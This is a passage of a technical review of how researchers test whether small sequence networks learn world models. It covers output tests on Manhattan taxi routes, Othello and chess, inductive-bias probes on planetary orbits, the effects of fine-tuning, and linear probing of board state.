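# Process interpretability of learned world models: how small networks arrive at their predictions

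## What it means to ask how a small world model predicts

A world model is a learned internal representation of an environment's states and how they change, which a neural network uses to predict or act. An environment's state is everything about it at one moment that matters for what can happen next, such as the position on a chessboard. Two networks can make the same correct predictions through different internal steps. Process-level interpretability, which researchers mostly publish under the name mechanistic interpretability, is the study of those steps. Researchers do much of this work on small worlds such as board games and street maps, where they know the true state at every moment and can check an account of the network's workings against it.

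In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head and use it to test actions before taking them, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Early AI programs used models that their programmers wrote by hand. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the idea because a network could build its model from data.

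Some networks are world models by design. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the agent that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built in 2018 had three parts: a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, another that predicts the next list, and a simple controller that learns to act inside the predictions. The later Dreamer systems developed the same scheme. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reduce it to two functions in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026). An encoder turns the observations and actions so far into an internal state z, and a dynamics model computes the next z from the current one and the chosen action. Applying the dynamics model repeatedly to predict many steps ahead without new observations is called a latent rollout.

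In this sort of system, an engineer has built in the world model, so we know where it is but not whether it is accurate. Researchers train other networks only to continue sequences, such as game moves or turns on a taxi ride. These networks have no built-in world model, but they may form a representation of the board or the streets anyway. Experiments are needed to find out whether they have formed one and what it does in the network.

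"Small" usually describes the world, not the network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) inspected a network with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Its world was the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets according to *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

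### A walker on five positions

A much smaller world, a walker on a line of five positions numbered 1 to 5, is enough to introduce the main ideas. The walker starts at 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. It can't move left from 1 or right from 5. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on this world and on shorter versions of the line. Each training sequence listed 100 moves, each chosen at random from the moves legal at that point. The networks received only the moves, not the positions, and had to give a probability for each possible next move.

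The correct answer depends only on the position. At 1, staying and moving right each have probability one half. At 5, staying and moving left each have probability one half. Anywhere in between, each of the three moves has probability one third.

### What a transformer computes

Most of the sequence models in this line of research are transformers, the design behind chatbots. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are words and pieces of words in a language model, and only "left", "stay" and "right" for the walker. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the sequence. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the network's layers update one after another.

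Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each place in the sequence, attention computes weights that sum to one and uses them to average information from the sequence up to that point. The MLP transforms the vector at each place separately. Both parts add their result to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the network converts each running vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Training compares the probabilities with the actual next move and adjusts the parameters to make that move more probable, without any explicit reference to positions or walls.

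A recurrent network, an older design, updates one internal state at every step, so its chain of calculation grows with the sequence. A transformer performs only one round of calculation per layer in each pass. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that the number of layers is typically far smaller than the length of the sequence. A transformer with six layers therefore cannot update a running total one move at a time over a hundred moves.

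### Three processes behind one set of predictions

Suppose the walker has made the moves right, right, stay, left, right, right. It now stands at 4. A network could arrive at that number in several ways.

One process is a running counter. It keeps the current position and updates it with each move, adding 1 for right, subtracting 1 for left and leaving it unchanged for stay. In the example, it passes through 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3 before reaching 4.

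Another process recomputes the position from the whole history at every step, as 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts (here 1 + 4 − 1 = 4), and doesn't store it between steps. This suits a transformer well, because attention spread evenly over the history yields the proportions of rights and lefts in a single layer, and an MLP can turn those proportions and the length of the history into a position. Liu and colleagues give a construction of this type for a simpler task, deciding whether a running count is odd or even.

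The last process is a memorised table, which stores each history from training with the right answer. The walker has 14,411 legal histories of exactly ten moves, so a table for short walks is feasible. For a hundred moves there are more than 10^43, while the training set that Vafa and colleagues used held ten million moves, or about 100,000 sequences. Any real table of long walks is therefore missing histories, and it has no answer for those.

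So new sequences will expose the table if the scoring is strict enough. A common score is the share of cases in which the move the network rates most probable is legal. Every network in Vafa and colleagues' experiments scored 100 per cent on the five-position line. But staying is legal at every position, so a network that always ranked "stay" first would get the same score with no information about the position. Vafa and colleagues then used harder tests.

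The counter adds the moves as they come and the recount adds them all at once, but both give the same total for every sequence of any length, including sequences with illegal moves. They are different procedures for computing the same function, so a behavioural test, which compares only outputs, cannot distinguish them, however strict its scoring.

An experimenter who can change the model's internal state can easily tell the counter from the recount. If the walker is at 3 and the experimenter overwrites the stored 3 with a 2, then feeds in a move to the right, the counter continues from 2 and gives 3, while the recount uses all the moves, which have not been altered, and gives 4. An intervention is a deliberate change like this, made during a run to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Beckmann and colleagues erased parts of the Manhattan network's record of a ride and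 concluded that the network keeps a running estimate of its position.

Many differences in process do affect the output, and a better test can detect these without inspection of the network. A network may have learned what Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. For the walker, two such rules would be that right is always possible after a left, and left after a right. Both are true, but neither helps once the walker has stayed put. Another network might keep a counter that stops at the walls, so that a "left" at position 1 leaves it at 1. This counter matches the recount on every legal walk but differs from it once a test includes an illegal move.

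Liu and colleagues studied the line with walls, where a blocked move has no effect. The order of moves matters here, because from position 1, left and then right ends at 2, while right and then left ends at 1. A plain count of rights and lefts gives the same result for both. They proved that a transformer still needs only two layers, however long the walk, because it can locate the most recent contact with a wall. The failure of a plain count therefore does not prove that a network works step by step, since a less obvious parallel method may give the same answers.

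Real networks also carry out their procedures only approximately, so two methods that are equivalent on paper can fail on different inputs. Liu and colleagues call the parallel methods that transformers learn "shortcuts", and found them brittle on sequences of unfamiliar length. Testing for such failures can give some evidence about the process without inspection, but the evidence is indirect, since more than one fault can produce the same wrong output.

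### What authors require of a world model

Researchers disagree about which of these processes count as world models. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also calls the term ambiguous. The term is most precise in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward. There it usually means a learned model of how states follow one another, paired with a reward predictor, that the agent can use to plan. But people also apply it to video generators that ignore actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude video generators from their analysis. They call a simulator faithful only if it preserves the full state and its predicted next state matches the encoding of what actually happens next.

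The disagreement is partly about how much we should be able to work out from a model. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a spectrum that the computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed, with the solar system as its example. The weakest model is a lookup table with fixed answers. A map shows where things are but not how they move. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows positions at different times, and a full simulator can also show what would happen if the sun were heavier. The walker's running counter resembles the orrery because it follows the motion but can't be used to work out what a sixth position would change.

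Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a definition should refer to the inside of the network at all. Vafa and colleagues (2024) define success by output alone. By their definition, a network has recovered a world if, after every valid history, it can generate exactly the continuations that the world's rules allow. The counter and the recount both pass this test, and so would a complete lookup table in a world where every game ends after a fixed number of moves.

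Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, reject that result. They point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. They add that the arguments in this field are really about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will extend beyond the test data.

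Their own definition starts from a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into data. They cut the network at an inner layer. A function f₁ leads from the data to the activations at that layer, and f₂ leads from there to the output. The network contains a world model M if two routes from W to M give the same result:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

On the left, φ describes the world directly, for instance by giving the walker's position. On the right, the network processes its observations and a function g reads M out of the activations. In practice g is a probe, a small separate model trained to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. Both φ and g have to be simple, because a complicated enough g could compute M itself, which the authors want to credit to the network.

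That much is still too easy to satisfy, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to rule out trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. This excludes a linear probe that finds the walker's position inside a network, because the position is 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. That is a weighted sum of the input tokens, so a linear probe on the raw moves would find it too. If blocked moves have no effect, as in the version that Liu and colleagues studied, no weighted sum of the moves gives the position, and the same probe result would be stronger evidence of a learned world model.

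A world model is *emergent*, in their terms, if no simple function recovers M from the output either. We would expect a model trained to name the position to represent it. The walker's task is a better test because the correct output is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4, so nobody could tell these positions apart from the probabilities.

A network can have a representation that meets all of these conditions without using it, so the authors also define *causal* world models. In the complete form, M determines the whole output: some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z) for the activations z. They expect to find this only in artificial tasks. The walker could be one, since its position determines every probability. In the weaker form, M determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's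 sentiment, and setting its value made the continuations positive or negative, although the neuron did not by itself determine the next character.

In practice the equations need to hold only closely, not exactly, so a network that combines a world model with rules of thumb can still meet the definition. The definition covers states but not how actions change them, which the authors leave to later work. It therefore treats the counter and the recount alike, provided both end with a readable position that shapes the output.

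Vafa and colleagues, who prefer output tests, argue in their 2025 paper that the internals of large networks are hard to understand, and that even a correct account of them may not reflect how a network behaves on new data. They also note that when several descriptions of the state can be read from the activations, an ordinary probe cannot determine which one the network uses. This last objection is strong against probing alone, but weaker against a definition that includes a causal condition, which interventions can check.

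Philosophers had already met the problem that structures count as models too easily. On one family of accounts, an inner structure represents an outer one partly through structural correspondence, meaning that the relations among its parts mirror the relations among the things outside. Five activation vectors in a row, each closest to its neighbours, correspond in this way to the walker's positions and equally well to the days from Monday to Friday. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that a correspondence helps settle what a structure represents only if it is *used*.

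*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025; since published in *Mind & Language*) divides this exploitation into two requirements. Later processing must be sensitive to the inner relations, and the system's success must depend on how closely those relations match the outside structure. For the walker, an experimenter could add one fixed "step right" vector to the activations and check whether it turns both 2 into 3 and 3 into 4. Scrambling the order of the five vectors should then make the predictions worse. The first requirement goes beyond the causal test in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because overwriting a single stored value can change the output even if the arrangement of the values doesn't matter.

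### Four questions about a process

The term "world model" covers so much that Beckmann and colleagues suggest studying "world modeling" as an activity with several parts instead of asking whether a network has a world model. The evidence can be sorted under four narrower questions.

*Is the state represented?* Probes can test this, subject to the cautions above about what the input already contains. Negative results also need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can combine moves into longer and longer blocks, storing for each block how it would change any starting position. A probe for the position would find little in the early layers of such a network, even though the network's method is exact.

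In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) stress that a successful probe shows that information is present but does not show whether the network uses it. They test use by activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the copied activations encode position 2, and the walker in the second run stands at 5. If the network then starts to give "right" as a possible move, it was using the information that the experimenter replaced.

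*How is the state updated?* The counter and the recount differ here. Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what several update methods should look like inside a network that tracks objects through a series of shuffles. Their reasoning also applies to the walker. A transformer that handles one move per layer needs about 16 layers for 16 moves. One that merges neighbouring blocks, doubling the number of moves covered with each layer, needs about four. A fully parallel recount finishes after a fixed number of layers, however long the walk. An experimenter can tell these methods apart, even when their outputs are identical, by checking at which layer the final position becomes readable for walks of different lengths.

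*How does the state become an output?* Something in the network has to turn position 5 into a low score for "right". A mistake about the state does not always affect the output. If the network mistakes position 2 for position 3, its next-move probabilities are still exactly right, but if it mistakes 5 for 4, it gives a third of the probability to an impossible move.

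## Tests that look only at outputs

A behavioural test can catch a mistake about the state, such as placing the walker at 3 instead of 2, only on inputs where the mistake changes the output. Researchers have built increasingly demanding tests to cover those inputs.

### Legal next moves

The simplest test is the legality score from the walker example, and networks also score highly on it in richer worlds. Vafa and colleagues report scores between 99.2 and 99.9 per cent for five kinds of network trained on Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over the discs they trap.

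In principle, next-move predictions are enough to test whether a network has recovered a world. Vafa and colleagues (2024) prove that, by their definition, a network has done so if and only if it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next moves after every valid history. But a network can come very close to this standard and still be very far from recovering the world. Their example is a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh is wrong only when a column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, although it has no information about any of them.

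The score is misleading because it averages over ordinary histories, and in most of them the exact state makes no difference to the next move. The paper shows two boards of this game for which every continuation shorter than four moves is either legal from both or illegal from both. About 8.8 × 10^27 continuations of 29 moves are legal from both.

### Comparing whole continuations

Their remedy comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s. It concerns worlds with finitely many states, in which each move leads to one definite next state. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is legal after both or after neither. The smallest description of the world has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. Histories that end in the same state therefore allow the same continuations, and any two different states have some continuation that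 is legal from only one of them.

On the five-position line, with the moves shortened to L, S and R, the histories "R" and "RRL" both end at position 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. Positions 2 and 3 have the same legal next moves, but "RRR" separates them. It is legal from 2, where it leads to 5, but illegal from 3, where the last step runs into the wall. "LL" also separates them, since it is legal from 3 but not from 2.

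Vafa and colleagues turned each half of the theorem into a test. The *compression* test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Suppose "R" and "RRL" end in the same state, but a network gets the walker's position wrong after a turn and treats "RRL" as position 3. Its next-move probabilities are correct after both histories, but it fails the test because it gives "RRR" a reasonable probability after "R" and almost none after "RRL".

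The *distinction* test takes two histories that end in different states, such as "R" and "RR", and compares the continuations that separate them in the world with those that separate them for the network. It counts only the separating continuations that are legal from both states until their last move, which form the boundary. *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. *Precision* is the share of the network's boundary that separates the two states in the world.

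A network needs to pass both tests. A network that always gave each of the walker's moves a probability of one third would have perfect compression, because it treats all histories alike, but zero distinction recall.

Trained networks rarely give a move a probability of exactly zero, so the authors counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, they drew 30 continuations from the network after one history in a pair and checked whether the network also allowed them after the other. The pair failed if the network disallowed even one.

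### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main application was a set of networks trained on taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real New York rides from early 2014 and generated routes between them on the street map. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and then a list of compass directions. One training set held 2.9 million shortest paths. Another held 31 million paths that were shortest after the researchers added random traffic delays. The largest held 91 million random walks (4.7 billion tokens), which started at random points and did not use the taxi data. The state in this world is the current intersection together with the destination.

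All three networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their top predictions were legal turns, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes between new pairs of origin and destination were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. The table shows that the networks did less well on the newer tests. It also includes two Othello networks, and its last two columns give the share of complete routes or games that were valid with and without detours.

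| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Taxi: shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
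| Othello: synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Even the random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states. It scored 100 per cent when the test compared only single next moves after the two histories.

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of them. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a route contained an impossible turn, it added a false street of at most half a mile, choosing the one that let as much of the remaining route as possible fit the map. The resulting map for the random-walk network had streets that ran in physically impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the same rate as the network made errors. The map from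 these routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

The control shows that the network's errors are not random, but it does not show that the network contains a map like the one in the drawing. A driver with an accurate map who is mistaken about his position would also try to take turns that do not exist, and the algorithm would record them as false streets. Beckmann and colleagues later examined the inside of this network and attributed the false streets to errors of this kind. The random pairs were also a hard test, since about a fifth of the network's routes between them were invalid, compared with about one in a hundred for ordinary test pairs.

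The detour test is closer to a practical problem. While the network generates a route, the experimenter sometimes replaces its chosen turn with another legal one that still leaves a valid way to the destination. The replacement is either random or "adversarial", meaning the legal turn that the network rates lowest. With a 1 per cent chance of an adversarial detour at each turn, the shortest-path network's valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. Test routes average about 38 turns, so only about a third would have contained a detour, and it seems that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk network was much more robust, still completing 74 per cent of routes when three turns in four were random detours and 51 per cent when they were adversarial.

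The detour test shows that the shortest-path network is too unreliable to use in a city with road closures, whatever the cause. The test cannot determine whether the fault lies in the network's map or in its tracking of the taxi's position, which matters to anyone who wants to repair the network or predict its next failure.

#### How firm are the taxi scores?

The compression score depends heavily on the threshold. In a smaller set of runs, Vafa and colleagues found that the random-walk network scored 0.16 with a threshold of 10 per cent, 0.46 with 1 per cent and 0.79 with 0.01 per cent. With the 0.01 per cent threshold, its distinction scores were 1.00 and 0.97. With a threshold of one in a million, compression rose to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11. They correctly conclude that no setting gives a perfect result. Still, a network with scores of 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 looks much less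 incoherent than one with a compression score of 0.50.

The original random-walk network had also made only one pass through its training data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that training had not converged after one pass and trained for six. Their standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85 per cent of routes when there were random detours at three-quarters of the turns.

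They also compared other training objectives, and the compression and detour scores did not always agree. A network that learned to predict several moves ahead scored 0.64 on compression, about the same as the standard network, but completed 95 per cent of routes with detours. Another, which used a different method of predicting several moves jointly, scored only 0.32 on compression but completed 87 per cent of routes with detours, slightly more than the standard network. Vafa and colleagues had found that the two measures agreed in their own networks and took this as support for the metrics. These later results suggest that the two measure partly different things. *Next-Latent Prediction*, which trains the network to predict its own next internal state, did best or joint best on both, with 0.71 and 95 per cent. Results also vary with the data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token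 Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves ahead does improve compression on the shortest-path rides.

A low compression score also has more than one possible explanation. The network may fail to detect that two routes have reached the same intersection, or it may detect this and then make mistakes during the long continuation. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct intersection from the network's activations after each route, even for pairs that failed the test.

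### Why random games give better scores

The two Othello networks in the table came from other researchers' earlier work. One was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games made up of legal moves. Both did well on next-move legality and completed every game legally when left alone. With a 10 per cent chance of a random detour at each move, the championship network completed 5 per cent of games legally and the synthetic one 97 per cent.

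Part of the gap comes from the training data. Champions almost never make legal but terrible moves, so training a network to copy them does not teach it to distinguish terrible moves from illegal ones. It gives both almost no probability, so both fall below the threshold and count as rejected. The shortest-path taxi network has the same problem because a legal turn away from the destination hardly ever occurs in its data. The low distinction scores of these networks therefore reflect both a failure to learn the rules and a correct estimate of what strong players or direct routes do. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because there the network only has to choose one legal move at a time. But a detour also leads to boards that are very rare in the championship data, so the test cannot separate a failure to learn the rules from a lack of training on such boards.

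These tests don't require access to a network's internals, so Vafa and colleagues could apply them in 2024 to commercial language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored 0.21 on compression.

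### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, designed an opponent that targets a network's weak points, whereas Vafa and colleagues' detours only lead it into unfamiliar situations. They call a network *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal history. They do not require it to generate all legal sequences, since no method can guarantee that a network will learn a language exactly from samples alone. They also need no probability threshold, because they look only at the network's chosen move. They criticise the threshold in the 2024 metrics as ad hoc.

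They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each, varying the games and the training objective. The strongest opponent plays White. For each of its legal moves, it checks the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The opponent succeeds if the network makes an illegal move at any point in the game.

On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the larger sets of actual or simulated games chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. The network trained in the usual way on ten million random games made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games when White played the network's own top-rated moves, corrected where necessary. An error rate of one in 400 moves would produce about the same figure over a long game. The figure rose to 67 per cent when White moved at random and to 97 per cent against the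 targeted opponent. With the adversarial detours from the taxi study, it was only 52 per cent. Across the 24 networks, the detours were about as effective as random moves, perhaps because a network's lowest-rated legal move is more or less arbitrary.

Networks trained on 16 million human games at first looked much better. The targeted opponent beat the plain version in just under 40 per cent of games that began with openings from the training data. When games began with 60 random moves instead, 30 by each side, the figure rose to 86 per cent. The network's apparent command of the rules depended on play staying close to human games.

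One illegal move proves that a network is unsound, but failing to find one proves much less because a better opponent might succeed, as the difference between detours and targeted search shows. An illegal move also does not identify the fault. Many of the networks became unreliable once games exceeded the 150-move training limit, and Balogh and Jelasity infer that these networks do not use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length. They may be right, but the networks also add a learned vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the limit were never trained. Those untrained vectors could spoil the output of a network even if its board representation is good.

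### Testing what a network learns next

A more demanding test examines how a network learns. A physicist who understands gravity can work out a new quantity from a few measurements, because the theory limits what the answer could be. Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a network with the right world model should behave similarly. If we retrain it on a few examples of a new task that depends only on the state, its answers on new inputs should also depend only on the state. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another, so they call their method an inductive bias probe. It is not a probe in the sense of a small model that reads activations.

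For the walker, it works as follows.

1. Toss a coin for each of the five positions to give it a label, 0 or 1. Every history that ends at a position gets that position's label.
2. Retrain (fine-tune) a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories.
3. Record the labels that the retrained copy predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat with fresh coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

Now compare pairs of histories across the 100 copies. "R" and "RRL" both end at 2, so they should always receive the same label as each other, whatever the coins said. "R" and "RR" end at different positions and should often receive different labels. Write m_D(x) for the label that the copy retrained on dataset D gives to history x, φ(x) for the true state, and 1(a, b) for a function that equals 1 if a and b are the same and 0 if they differ. The bias towards respecting state and the bias towards distinguishing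 state are

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

where E is the average over datasets and pairs of histories. A network that gave every history the same label would have a perfect R-IB but would fail on D-IB. Two different positions share a label half of the time by chance, so even an ideal learner could not reach 1 on the raw D-IB. The authors therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative network.

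They ran the test on five designs: a simple recurrent network; an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with better control over what it keeps; a transformer; and Mamba and Mamba-2, newer designs that also carry a state from step to step. For comparison, they put untrained copies with random parameters through the same fine-tuning. The untrained copies' scores are in brackets.

| Network | Walker R-IB | Walker D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
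|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

All the trained networks had perfect legality scores on the walker, but none came close to 1 on both measures. These scores were high on short lines and fell as the line grew from two positions to five. The transformer did worst throughout. The other four designs all carry a state along the sequence, which may be why they did better, but the scores alone can't show this.

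#### Grouping states by their legal moves

The paper then tested whether the mistakes follow a pattern in which networks tend to merge states that permit the same moves. It compared pairs of different states that have the same legal next moves, such as positions 2 and 3, with pairs that have different ones, such as 2 and 5. If networks do merge such states, D-IB should be lower for the first group. It was lower for every network in both worlds. The transformer scored 0.63 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.71 on the others for the walker, and 0.46 and 0.63 for Othello.

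In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. This makes sense because training on next moves rewards only enough information about the board to determine which moves are legal. The networks tend to merge states that have the same legal moves, but they still keep some distinctions between them. A network that kept only the current set of legal moves would lose track of the walker as soon as it left a wall, and these networks do not.

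#### Reading the probe's scores

Some of the results in the table cast doubt on the probe. On Othello, the untrained transformer matches the trained one on R-IB and clearly beats it on D-IB. Taken at face value, this would mean that training on 20 million games moved the transformer's inductive bias away from the board. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on three other questions about the board, previous training helped every design on every question. When the question was which colour has more discs, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent.

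The authors write that networks with better probe scores also transferred better to these questions. They cite correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), without giving the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes to within rounding, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The published figures therefore don't support the claim that good probe scores predict better transfer. An extreme value for the untrained recurrent network accounts for much of the negative correlation, so it would also be rash to conclude that good probe scores harm transfer.

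The scores also shift with the amount of retraining. With 10 labelled Othello examples, the trained transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB. With 500 examples, its R-IB score fell to 0.58 and its D-IB score rose to 0.85. Comparing networks under one fixed procedure is therefore more informative than any single score.

### Good orbits, strange forces

The best-known result of the 2025 paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses and the distance, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also makes this step from description to explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions, using 20 billion tokens of positions from ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten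 planets each. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

The state in Newton's theory consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous quantities, so the paper could not count matching labels. Instead, it fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, and measured how far apart the predictions were for each pair of inputs. It compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

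They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force itself. Given 1 per cent of the true values for our own solar system, it predicted the force vectors poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 systems, they used only the strength of the force and ran a symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions. The search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five omit distance, although the training data included two labelled points from each test orbit and only distance varies along an orbit. The same search recovered the correct law all five times from the oracle's predictions. In a small trial, three commercial language models that received ten force values per system in their prompts did not produce Newton's law either.

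Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because all five describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits a set of predictions well, a search may return a different bad one each time. The experiment does show that this network, retrained in this way, does not predict forces that follow Newton's law. The oracle shows that the search can find the law when the predictions are based on the true state, but the oracle was given that state and did not have to extract it from positions. The cause of the network's failure remains open. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute it to design choices such as dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins.

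### Does retraining change what the test measures?

Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so the experimenter is no longer testing the network that predicted the orbits. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to see how much this matters. They froze the trained network and fitted only a linear readout of the force to its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions unlike those in training, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The network's force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 after full fine-tuning and 0.65 after retraining only the last layer.

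A before-and-after comparison of the network's activations showed that fine-tuning had weakened the traces of each planet's speed and distance from its star but left those of the planet's mass intact. A likely reason is that the star had the same mass in every fine-tuning example, so the network could fit these examples without the general relationships it needed elsewhere.

Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulation of exploding stars, whose next state the networks had never learned to predict well. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy was off by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, evidently because the network learned the energy from the labels.

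This is strong evidence against treating the force experiment as a measurement of what the original network contained. The readout also has limits. A linear readout of the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network must have made the force easier to read, but neither result shows that the network uses anything like a force to predict orbits. Many quantities that shrink with distance would correlate well with gravity, and the formula derived from the readout was an inverse-square term plus a remainder.

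Vafa and colleagues can reply that they set out to study how a network learns, not what it contains. Someone who plans to fine-tune an orbit model for a new task in physics needs to know whether its knowledge survives fine-tuning, and here it did not. Their comparison with untrained copies, which they made for the walker and Othello, also guards against the kind of false success seen with the exploding stars, because a copy that starts from random parameters can learn from the labels too. It does not guard against the opposite error, in which fine-tuning erases a quantity that the original network had represented. The result then looks the same as if the network had never represented the quantity, and distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with the activations before retraining.

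## Reading and editing the state a network keeps: board games and mazes

Probing avoids this side effect of fine-tuning because the experimenter freezes the network and trains only the probe. Researchers have applied probes, and edits based on them, to networks trained on Othello, chess and mazes.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a network that predicts Othello moves keeps track of square C4, which can be empty, black or white. Let x be the residual stream after some layer, at the place of the latest move. In the Othello networks below, x is a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe is

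p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of 3 × 512 weights. Each row of W produces a score for one of the three answers by taking a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A row also defines a direction in the space of activations: the further x lies in that direction, the higher the score. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the frozen network on many games and record x after each move.
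2. Replay the games under the real rules, and label each x with the true contents of C4.
3. Adjust W until the probe's probabilities fit the labels.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on games that it did not see in step 3.

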